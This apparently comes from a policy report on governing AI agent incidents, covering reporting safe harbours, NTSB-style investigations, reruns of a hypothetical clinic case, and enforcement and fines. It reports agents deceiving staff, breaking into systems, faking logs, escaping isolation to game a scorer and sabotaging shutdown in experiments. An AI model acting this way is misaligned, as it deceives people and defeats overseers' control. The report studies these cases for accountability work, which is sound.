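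The case for a safe harbour is that, without one, a company can expect to pay less by hiding a near miss than by reporting it. Suppose a company discovers a near miss caused by a fault for which a regulator could fine it €1 million, and outsiders would discover the near miss only one time in ten. The company can expect to pay €1 million if it reports the near miss, but only €100,000 on average if it keeps quiet.

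A legislature can change this by penalising companies that don't report, but the total penalty would have to exceed €10 million for reporting to be cheaper. If outsiders would discover only one near miss in a hundred, it would have to exceed €100 million. The EU caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a fine that large is possible only for companies with a turnover above about €3.3 billion. The legislature could instead create a safe harbour, which removes the fine for companies that report. This works no matter how rarely outsiders discover near misses, so it is most useful for events that are easy to hide.

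Critics object that a safe harbour shields negligence. A developer could ignore basic security for years, file a prompt report when an agent escapes, and avoid a penalty it deserved. Competitors that had paid for proper security would be at a disadvantage. Comparisons with aviation do not fully answer this objection, because aviation's system mainly protects individuals who admit mistakes, whereas an AI safe harbour would protect the company that set the budget and the deadlines.

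The objection is strong against complete immunity, but a safe harbour can be much narrower. Aviation's safe harbour does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. An AI law could stop a board from using a company's report as evidence against it, but still let the board use logs, documents and witnesses. The company could lose this protection if its report was late or misleading, or if it had known about the fault and left it in place. The protection should not affect claims by victims. If the man in the care home breaks his hip, he should still be able to get compensation even if the software firm reports the incident honestly.

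The EU already offers a weaker protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it does not stop officials from using what they learn from the report.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports safe harbours but also suggests a deposit, which developers would get back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. This would reward openness without excusing negligence, though the deposit would have to be very large to matter to a leading developer.

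GovAI's suggestion to start with a pilot is sensible, because nobody has tested a safe harbour on AI companies. A pilot limited to near misses would show whether companies report more, and would risk little if the critics are right. Extending the protection to harm events would be harder to justify, since victims and journalists often expose such events anyway.

### Too many reports

Low reporting thresholds could overwhelm a small agency. Suppose 30 companies each run a million agent tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 ends in a near miss. The agency would receive 3,000 reports a day, which would take 1,000 working hours to read at 20 minutes each. That is about three and a half times the working hours that the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit has in a day. Staff might then miss a report of a dangerous new fault among thousands of reports about failed logins.

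Sorting reports by urgency solves most of this problem. Harm and loss of control need a quick notice of a few lines, then a full report once the company has investigated. That way, engineers don't have to write long reports while they are still trying to stop an agent. Near misses can go into a monthly summary that lists each fault once and how often it occurred, since three thousand near misses may come from only a few dozen faults. Arnold and Llerena also recommend periodic and combined reports for less urgent matters.

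Companies would then do much of the sorting and could hide a serious event in a harmless category. The board should therefore draw a random sample of the underlying events each month and grade them itself. If it grades many of them as more serious than the company did, it can require that company to report events individually until its grading improves.

Aviation shows that a large number of reports can be manageable. It has produced two million in almost fifty years, an average of about 800 a week. AI regulators' problem so far has been too few reports. In August 2026, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53's requirements.

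Sorting reports by severity alone would miss some important faults, because a fault can look trivial in each report. If an AI agent deleted an epilepsy dose from a care home's medication list and a nurse restored it within minutes, the report would rank near the bottom. But if nine other care homes reported the same deletion that month, the board would have good reason to suspect the agent and contact the firm that sells it before a temporary nurse follows an incorrect list.

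## Investigating harm caused by an autonomous action

A board usually learns from an incident report what went wrong, but not why. An inquiry is meant to find out why, and air accident investigators have more practice at this than almost anyone. An AI agent is easier to investigate than an aeroplane in one respect, because investigators can put the same agent back in the same situation hundreds of times. They need access to the model to do this, but in the best-known case of 2026, the outside investigators were never able to run the main model involved.

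### How air accident investigators work

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents involving trains, road vehicles, ships and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent a repeat, but it cannot regulate transport or start enforcement action. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had 416 employees in September 2025 and handles more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year.

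The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or hand over evidence. After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take charge of them. The airline and the manufacturer usually join the investigation as "parties" and send technical specialists, who help gather facts under the NTSB's lead investigator. The parties may propose findings, but only the board's members decide the probable cause. Lawyers, insurers and people who represent victims cannot be parties.

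This system gives investigators the help of the engineers who know the aircraft best, and an AI inquiry would need a developer's engineers for the same reason. However, it also lets the company see much of the evidence before the victims' families do. The NTSB therefore forbids parties to release information on their own. In 2018, it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system because Tesla had published its own account, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

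Federal law keeps the NTSB's report, including its finding of probable cause, out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still use most of the underlying facts, such as flight data, but they have to prove the cause again with their own experts.

The NTSB's recommendations have no legal force. If it addresses one to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The NTSB had issued 15,682 recommendations by September 2025 and believes many became standard practice because of its reputation for objectivity. A new AI board would lack that reputation, so it would depend more on a rule requiring companies to reply publicly.

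Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets out how countries share an accident investigation. The country where the accident happened leads, and the home countries of the airline and the manufacturer may send representatives. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame should be separate. No comparable treaty covers AI. If one did, Australia would probably have led an investigation of the Medicare breach, with American officials taking part.

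These methods also work when no person is operating the machine. In October 2026, the NTSB made six safety recommendations after finding that an uncrewed US government vessel was hard to detect and inadequately monitored.

### Why the NTSB left the transport department

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also included the FAA, the air safety regulator. Investigators in that position may have to conclude that their own department's weak rule or poor inspection contributed to a crash.

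In 1972, a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Ontario but landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the FAA let the manufacturer arrange them instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974, the cargo door of another DC-10 came off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

Later that year, Congress passed a law that cut the NTSB's ties to the department, reasoning that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was fully independent of the others. The law also authorised the NTSB to evaluate how well government agencies protect transport safety, which would have been awkward while it was under the department. The NTSB still has some role in enforcement, because pilots can appeal to it against FAA penalties.

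An AI board that both audits and investigates would have the same conflict of interest. If it passes an agent in March and the agent harms someone in May, its investigators may have to report that their colleagues missed an obvious fault.

### Preserving the evidence

Suppose a hospital's skin clinic uses an AI agent to manage appointments. One Thursday evening, a manager tells it to get the waiting list under six weeks by the end of the week. The agent texts patients to ask if they still need their follow-up appointments. On Friday morning, it cancels the appointments of everyone who has not replied, including a woman whose doctor wanted to check a mole. Three months later, another doctor diagnoses her with melanoma, which the appointment would probably have caught earlier.

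The board first orders the hospital, the software firm that built the agent and the AI company that supplied the model to delete nothing. The order may come too late. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, though it kept them longer when it detected a violation of its policies. Under a policy like that, the log of the cancellations would have been deleted two months before the diagnosis. Some customers also had agreements under which the company normally stored nothing.

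Investigators need more than the log and the version records to recreate what happened that night. Ezell and colleagues recommend also recording settings, such as how much randomness the model uses, and what each tool contained before, during and after the agent used it. For the clinic, that means a copy of the appointment list as it stood on Thursday evening. The AI company must also keep the original model usable, because it may have since moved its customers to a newer one.

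### Building a timeline

The investigators then put the records from every company in chronological order. The agent's log shows that it sent the texts at 10.40 pm and cancelled the appointments at 7 am, when many patients had not yet looked at their phones. The phone company's records show that 31 texts, including the woman's, never arrived. The agent's log alone would have suggested that she had ignored the message.

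Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out its choice. The term "cognitive errors" describes visible mistakes and does not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

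In the clinic's case, the agent made an error of understanding when it treated silence as a sign that a patient no longer needed care. The manager's deadline, the undelivered texts and the permission to cancel appointments without asking anyone are contextual factors. The software's failure to check whether a text had arrived is a system factor.

This framework helps investigators avoid stopping at the first plausible cause. It also identifies changes each organization could make. The AI company could retrain the model, the software firm could add a check, and the hospital could withdraw a permission. But at this stage the possible causes are only hypotheses, and investigators cannot tell from the timeline which of them made a difference.

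### Rerunning the case

To find out, the investigators build a copy of the clinic's system with invented patients and simulated staff. Before the first run, they define the act they are looking for as cancelling a follow-up appointment that a doctor had requested, without the patient's agreement. They run the agent 200 times under the original conditions. They then withdraw its permission to cancel appointments, change nothing else, and run it another 200 times. Finally, they restore the permission and soften the instruction to "please try to bring waiting times down to six weeks".

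| Conditions | Runs with the act | Rate | Plausible range for the true rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the night | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8% to 17% |
| Without the permission | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| With the reworded instruction | 20 of 200 | 10% | 7% to 15% |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 24 and 2 less than once in 10,000 times. Because nothing else changed, the investigators can conclude that the permission contributed to such cancellations in this situation.

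They can also estimate how likely it is that the real cancellation depended on the permission. Let *p*₁ be the rate with the permission and *p*₀ the rate without it. If withdrawing the permission never causes a cancellation that would not otherwise have happened, the share of cancellations that depend on it is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ = (0.12 − 0.01)/0.12 ≈ 0.92.

There is about a 92% chance that the woman would have kept her appointment if the hospital had withheld the permission, provided the copy closely resembles the real system. With so few runs, anything from about 65% to 98% is plausible.

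The gap between 24 and 20 supports no conclusion, because two sets of 200 runs under identical conditions would differ by at least four more often than not. It does not show that the wording is harmless either, since softening it might have lowered the true rate by as much as eight percentage points or raised it by four. The investigators would need about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 12% to 10%.

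The permission alone does not explain the harm, because the agent had it in all of the first 200 runs and did no harm in 176 of them. Withdrawing it would not make the agent safe either. In the two remaining cases, the agent emailed the simulated receptionist, falsely claimed that the patients wanted to cancel, and let her cancel the appointments. The agent did harm in 12% of the first 200 runs, but this is not its rate in ordinary work, because every run began with a full clinic and a tight deadline.

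The counts do not show who was at fault. The hospital may have granted the permission carelessly, or the software firm may have switched it on by default without telling anyone.

If the act had never recurred, the original log could still have been accurate, because the copy might lack some detail that mattered on the night, or the act might be rare.

### When causes combine

Investigators who change one factor at a time can miss causes that work together. Suppose the agent could cancel appointments through either the clinic's calendar or the hospital's main booking system. Withdrawing only one permission might make little difference, because the agent would use the other route, but withdrawing both might almost eliminate the problem. Investigators should therefore also test combinations of factors that the timeline suggests.

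Ezell and colleagues describe a real case that may have been of this kind. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become too flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but together caused the problem.

Training is the hardest factor to vary. To find out whether the agent learned to treat silence as agreement from some of its training data, the AI company might have to train another version without that data. This would be too expensive for one clinic, but it could be worthwhile after a very serious incident or when several hospitals report the same behaviour.

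### From causes to recommendations

The NTSB often names several contributing factors in addition to the probable cause. The board could do the same here: "The probable cause of the missed appointment was the agent's decision to treat an unanswered text as consent. The contributing factors were the agent's permission to cancel without approval and software that did not check whether texts had arrived."

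Each recommendation then goes to an organization that can carry it out. The board asks the hospital to require a staff member to approve cancellations. It asks the software firm to show that staff member which texts failed to arrive, and the AI company to add the scenario to the tests for its next model.

The board also has to check whether the changes work. It reruns the case with the new approval step and finds that the agent sometimes claims the patients have agreed, so a busy receptionist approves the cancellations. The software firm therefore has to show the patient's actual reply beside the agent's request. Six months later, when the firm moves to a newer model, the board runs the case again.

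This procedure is still largely untested on AI agents. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent". One project they cite uses language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports. This could save investigators time, but they would still have to test each suggestion.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

A new session of the same model usually has no memory of the night the agent cancelled the appointments, so investigators can't rely on its explanation of why. It can read the log, as anyone can, and suggest a motive that fits. It may also agree with different motives that investigators propose, such as that it was trying to please the manager or that it thought the patients had recovered.

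The reasoning an agent wrote during the run is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. It can reveal a false assumption that investigators would not have guessed, though it may leave out what drove the action. Training can also make it less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide bad behaviour.

Agents can also tamper with the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, in the Hugging Face case, agents faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts that outsiders examined. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests of the method. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out, since a good fake would be hard to detect. In October, METR recommended protecting monitoring tools as strictly as other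 critical security systems.

Caution about motives also works in the agent's favour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", argues that a harmful act alone does not show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. It adds that when researchers have looked more closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

An agent's account is most useful as a source of ideas to test. If the clinic's agent wrote that it had to finish by Friday, investigators can rerun the task without the deadline and count the cancellations again.

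### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that an inquiry can discover a lot, but can also miss a lot when the company under investigation sets the terms. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

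OpenAI missed warnings before agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May and another found related activity on 27 June. On 4 July, the agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and wiped the messages, then approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening, agents had created a new message board. After the attack, OpenAI took about another week to work out what had happened. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

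OpenAI investigated the breach itself and invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company, where they read messages and transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

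METR had no legal powers. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that it marked in the report every redaction important to its conclusions. One of the marked redactions concerns how the main model was trained and used.

METR's most useful conclusion was that the agents behind the breach mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked. Early accounts had described the breach as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they were looking for a general method of cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the answers and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Removing impossible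 tasks might therefore have weakened the main motive, which better protection for the answers would have left in place.

This understanding depended on access that OpenAI could have refused. The original plan was a two-day visit and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. According to Jackson and Ford, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" during the last visit. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but a less willing company could have ended access after the first visit and left the public with a much less accurate report.

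The team could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but a secure laboratory could have allowed controlled reruns. Without reruns, outsiders could not measure how often the model would repeat the behaviour if the tasks were possible to complete or the agents could not communicate.

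There were also too many records for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The team could not rule out that it had lied. They could not have completed the analysis in six days without AI, but a public board should at least use a model that had no part in the incident and repeat a sample of the work by hand.

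The agreed scope excluded several important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. It also excluded the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) presents the company's own report as the fuller account of events before and after the attack. OpenAI states there that the safeguards it uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR's investigation did not cover that claim.

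In July, METR had proposed something much more thorough. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

METR is also unusually frank about the pressure on a voluntary investigator. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A board with subpoena power would not face this pressure because it could investigate without an invitation.

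### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

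OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message until the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email.

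OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Services Australia could examine its own server, but OpenAI held the agent's instructions, reasoning and version history. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to members of parliament.

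The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The Prime Minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). These bodies understood the government's systems well, but Services Australia's own handling of the incident was in question. Unlike an Australian royal commission, a departmental review also cannot compel a company to give evidence.

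The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticised the government, whose well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks were not designed to recognise an AI company's own agent acting without permission. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider its implications beyond the technical repair.

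The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. They include considering compulsory incident reports with deadlines and exploring staff exchanges with leading AI companies. Exchanges could give officials expertise they lack, but someone on loan from an AI company should not investigate that company. The government at first withheld the review itself, and the Prime Minister suggested this was for national security reasons.

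The review was mainly about Australia's preparedness, with chapters on relations with AI companies, reporting duties, criminal law, crisis management and cyber security. It helped explain why the response was slow, but it was not designed to explain why the agent broke in. Investigators studying the agent would have asked whether it would still break in if the first website gave it the data, if its instructions forbade bypassing access controls, or if it had the safeguards of a public model.

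### Keeping inquiry apart from punishment

Some Australian AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution. The rapid review, which examined what had gone wrong, suggested considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

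One argument for separating safety inquiries from prosecutions is that the people who know most about an incident are then more likely to talk. The engineer who approved a risky test can explain why it seemed safe, which warnings the team had seen and what would have changed the decision. If investigators can pass these answers to a prosecutor, the engineer's lawyer will probably advise silence. The inquiry then loses information that appears in no log, and the next company may make the same mistake.

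A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person or company broke a particular law, and may ignore causes that do not help the case. In the clinic, nobody committed an offence by recording the woman's phone number wrongly, but a safety investigator would still need to know about the error, because correcting phone numbers might prevent the next missed appointment.

The main objection is that victims and the public are owed accountability. The woman with melanoma may need money for treatment, and she has a reasonable claim to know who decided that an agent could cancel her appointment. A negligent company could also escape the penalty it deserved, as it could under a safe harbour that is too broad.

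This is a convincing objection to replacing punishment with inquiry, but separate bodies can pursue both at the same time. Safety investigators would find the causes and publish them. A regulator, the police or the victim's lawyers would build their own case, with their own interviews and the usual legal protections for people under suspicion.

Safety investigators and prosecutors need rules for sharing evidence. Logs, emails and model versions existed before the inquiry, so both should be able to use them. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy so that neither body could alter the evidence or withhold it from the other. Interviews with the safety investigators should not be used in court, except perhaps when a witness deliberately lied. This protection cannot be perfect, because prosecutors can read the published report and learn where to look for evidence.

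There also has to be a rule for when the police take priority in an investigation. In American transport accidents, the FBI takes priority over the NTSB if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime, though the NTSB can continue its own investigation. This rule would need rewording for AI agents, because a break-in by an agent can look like an intentional crime even if no person wanted it. The police should take priority only if there is evidence that a person intended the harm.

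Copying the American rule on lawsuits exactly would be unfair to victims of AI agents. An airline passenger's family can hire an expert to interpret the flight data, but the woman in the clinic case cannot rerun a model someone else owns. A court should be able to exclude the board's interviews and its opinion on the probable cause, but still let her show that the agent cancelled appointments in 24 of 200 runs with the permission and in 2 of 200 without it.

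## Orders, penalties and the company's right to answer

An inquiry's recommendations have no legal force, so somebody also needs the power to make companies act. Suppose 6,000 small employers use an AI payroll agent that pays 90,000 people on the last working day of each month. Auditors find that about one in 5,000 payments goes to a thief because the agent changed the employee's bank details in response to a forged email. The table lists the measures a board could take, roughly from mildest to most severe.

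| Measure | What the board would do about the payroll agent | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Publish the fault and name the firm that sells the agent | The agent carries on as before, and more thieves may learn of the fault |
| Corrective plan | Require the firm to propose a repair, with dates | The firm largely sets the pace |
| Binding commitment | Turn the firm's offer to confirm changes by phone into a legal duty | It covers only what the firm offered |
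| Interim order | Block changes to bank details while the investigation continues | The early evidence may be wrong |
| Restriction | Bar the agent from changing bank details at all | It has to reach all 6,000 employers |
| Recall | Make the firm switch the agent off everywhere | Employers need another way to pay wages |
| Fine | Make the firm pay for having ignored warnings | It does not repair the agent |
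| Criminal referral | Send prosecutors evidence that managers hid the fault | A case can take years and needs stronger proof |

The ranking is only approximate, because a recall can cost a company more than a fine. A board will also often need to combine measures, such as restricting the agent to protect employees on the next payday and fining the firm to give it a reason to take the next warning seriously.

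### Graduated enforcement

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should normally start with persuasion and escalate only if a company does not cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, with advice or a warning, and very few reach prosecution or the loss of a licence at the top. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

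The argument depends on the regulator and the company dealing with each other repeatedly. Companies hide faults from a regulator that always punishes, and they can safely ignore one that only persuades. If they expect a mild response to cooperation and a severe one to defiance, cooperating is usually in their interest. The severe measures therefore influence companies even if the regulator rarely uses them.

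Escalating enforcement step by step suits the developers of advanced models fairly well, since there are few of them and a board would deal with each for years. It works less well for small firms that a board may deal with only once. Starting with the mildest measure is also a poor idea in an emergency, such as when an AI agent is emptying bank accounts, so a board must be able to skip steps.

EU law has most of these steps. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office begin a structured dialogue with the provider of a general-purpose model. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers safeguards against a large-scale risk, the European Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Commission can also ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, the Commission can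 fine a provider that does not comply.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman mentioned the power to recall models and reserved it for "extreme cases".

Australia already has a similar set of escalating orders for internet-connected devices. Its *Cyber Security Act 2024* provides for compliance notices, stop notices and recall notices, and for a public announcement if a company ignores a recall notice. Companies can ask for an internal review of each notice.

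The American state laws on advanced AI provide very few enforcement steps. In California, New York and Illinois, the main response to a violation is for the attorney general to sue for a fine. Perez found no American law specific to AI that authorizes anyone to halt a running system.

### Stopping an agent that runs in thousands of places

Perez had two language models from rival companies classify incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. The true share may be lower, because a database of harms will miss many systems that somebody stopped in time. Where a stop would have been possible, the main obstacle was a lack of clear legal authority in cases such as fraud and deepfakes, and a lack of technical means in cases involving agents or physical harm. In the latter cases, a new legal power would achieve little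 unless companies also had to build a way to stop their agents.

It can be difficult to decide where to stop an agent. If the board orders the AI company to cut off the payroll agent's model, the payroll software may switch to a backup model and carry on. Payments that have already reached the banks will still go through. A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off the copies on other people's computers.

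Acting on the software that carries out the model's requests is usually more effective. Perez points out that revoking that software's passwords or cutting its connections works whatever the model produces.

Telling the agent to stop is less reliable. Perez cites an experiment with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. They did this even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and a test with more realistic scenarios found a rate of about 16%. Agents can also stop too readily. One deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. A system for delivering stop orders therefore needs a secure way to check who sent them.

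Shutting down a system can itself do harm. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so operators follow a fixed sequence. On a railway, halting one train affects others across the network. If the payroll agent keeps running with the fault, about 18 of the 90,000 employees will lose their wages on payday. If the board switches it off the day before, all 90,000 may get their wages late, and some will miss a rent payment. Blocking changes to bank details and letting the payments continue would be much better.

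A good stop order specifies which actions must end, who must end them, what replaces the agent, which records to keep and what would allow a restart. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

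The June 2026 order against Anthropic illustrates the last gap. Anthropic restored access to its models in stages, and its public model was available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then it had trained a filter that blocked the method shown to bypass its safeguards. Requiring such a filter was a sensible condition for restoring access because testers could check it, but no law had set that condition in advance. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

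Perez proposes that companies maintain a working stop control at each point where someone could halt an agent. A board could check this with unannounced drills that use simulated payments. Perez also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI. The payroll firm, for example, could keep a simple program that repeats last month's wage payments.

A third proposal would give public authorities emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on. This would help if the firm refused to act or could not be reached, but the power needs tight limits, because shutting down a shared data centre would also stop unrelated services.

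### Fines in the EU and the United States

Maximum fines vary widely. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Article 101*, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
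| EU AI Act, prohibited uses of AI | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, in court |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The attorney general, in court |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same as in New York | The attorney general, in court |

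The EU can also fine a company for refusing to answer an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). To fine a model provider, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

The American fines apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make misleading statements about safety, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. Illinois also fines them for failing to get an independent audit. None of the three laws directly penalises causing harm, so a developer that followed a weak framework and reported a disaster on time might owe no fine under these laws, though victims could still sue under others.

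Legislators had considered much larger fines. The California Legislature cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, and New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the first fine could have reached $50 million. When Illinois enacted its law, the state's attorney general said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

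### How much the fines deter

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, a company breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum penalty is €600 million. If officials catch one violation in ten, the expected penalty is €60 million, or about 26 hours of turnover. Under a $1 million cap, it is $100,000, or less than three minutes of turnover.

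Suppose the company could gain €30 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. The EU's maximum fine would make the early release not worth it, but the American cap of $1 million would make almost no difference. Better detection would not solve the problem, because a company certain to pay the $1 million would still keep most of the gain.

Repeated violations narrow the gap. If a developer failed to report 100 incidents and New York discovered ten of them, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine, or $28 million in total. This total assumes that a court would treat them as ten violations rather than one continuing failure.

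Actual EU fines may also fall well below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of the company's commitments. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If companies expect a fine of a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty in the example falls to €6 million, and skipping the tests becomes profitable again.

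The model leaves out reputation. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that companies also risk losing the public's goodwill. That could cost a well-known developer far more than $1 million, but only if the public learns of the violation. The risk therefore adds little pressure when a company expects to keep a violation secret.

Losing access to a market can cost more than any fine. If the company earns a fifth of its €20 billion annual revenue in the EU, a three-month ban there would cost it €1 billion, compared with a maximum fine of €600 million. But European businesses would lose the model too, so the company may doubt that officials would impose a ban. A narrower restriction, such as barring new customers, would be a more believable threat.

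The model also treats a company as one person, but the shareholders pay the fine, while the manager who skipped the tests may have collected a bonus and left. No fine can properly deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company could not pay for the damage. For risks like that, a board needs to check safeguards before the harm occurs.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

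Criminal law could cover cases that fines do not, but when an AI agent breaks into a website, prosecutors may find nobody at the company who intended it. Australia is considering a new offence after the Medicare breach that could avoid this problem. Bot Mutiny describes it as a "failure to prevent" offence. The review by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C) called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct" to balance the commercial pressure to develop AI quickly.

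In Australia, if someone working for a company bribes a foreign official for its benefit, the company is guilty of an offence unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence could make a developer guilty if its AI agent broke into a computer system, and prosecutors would not have to identify a guilty engineer. The developer would have a defence if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the break-in.

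Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable steps for a technology this new, so a vague offence could punish honest mistakes or lead companies to write lengthy procedures that change little. It would be fairer to base the offence on published criteria that the company could have checked beforehand, such as a ban on testing an AI model's hacking skills on a computer that can reach the internet.

### The company's right to answer

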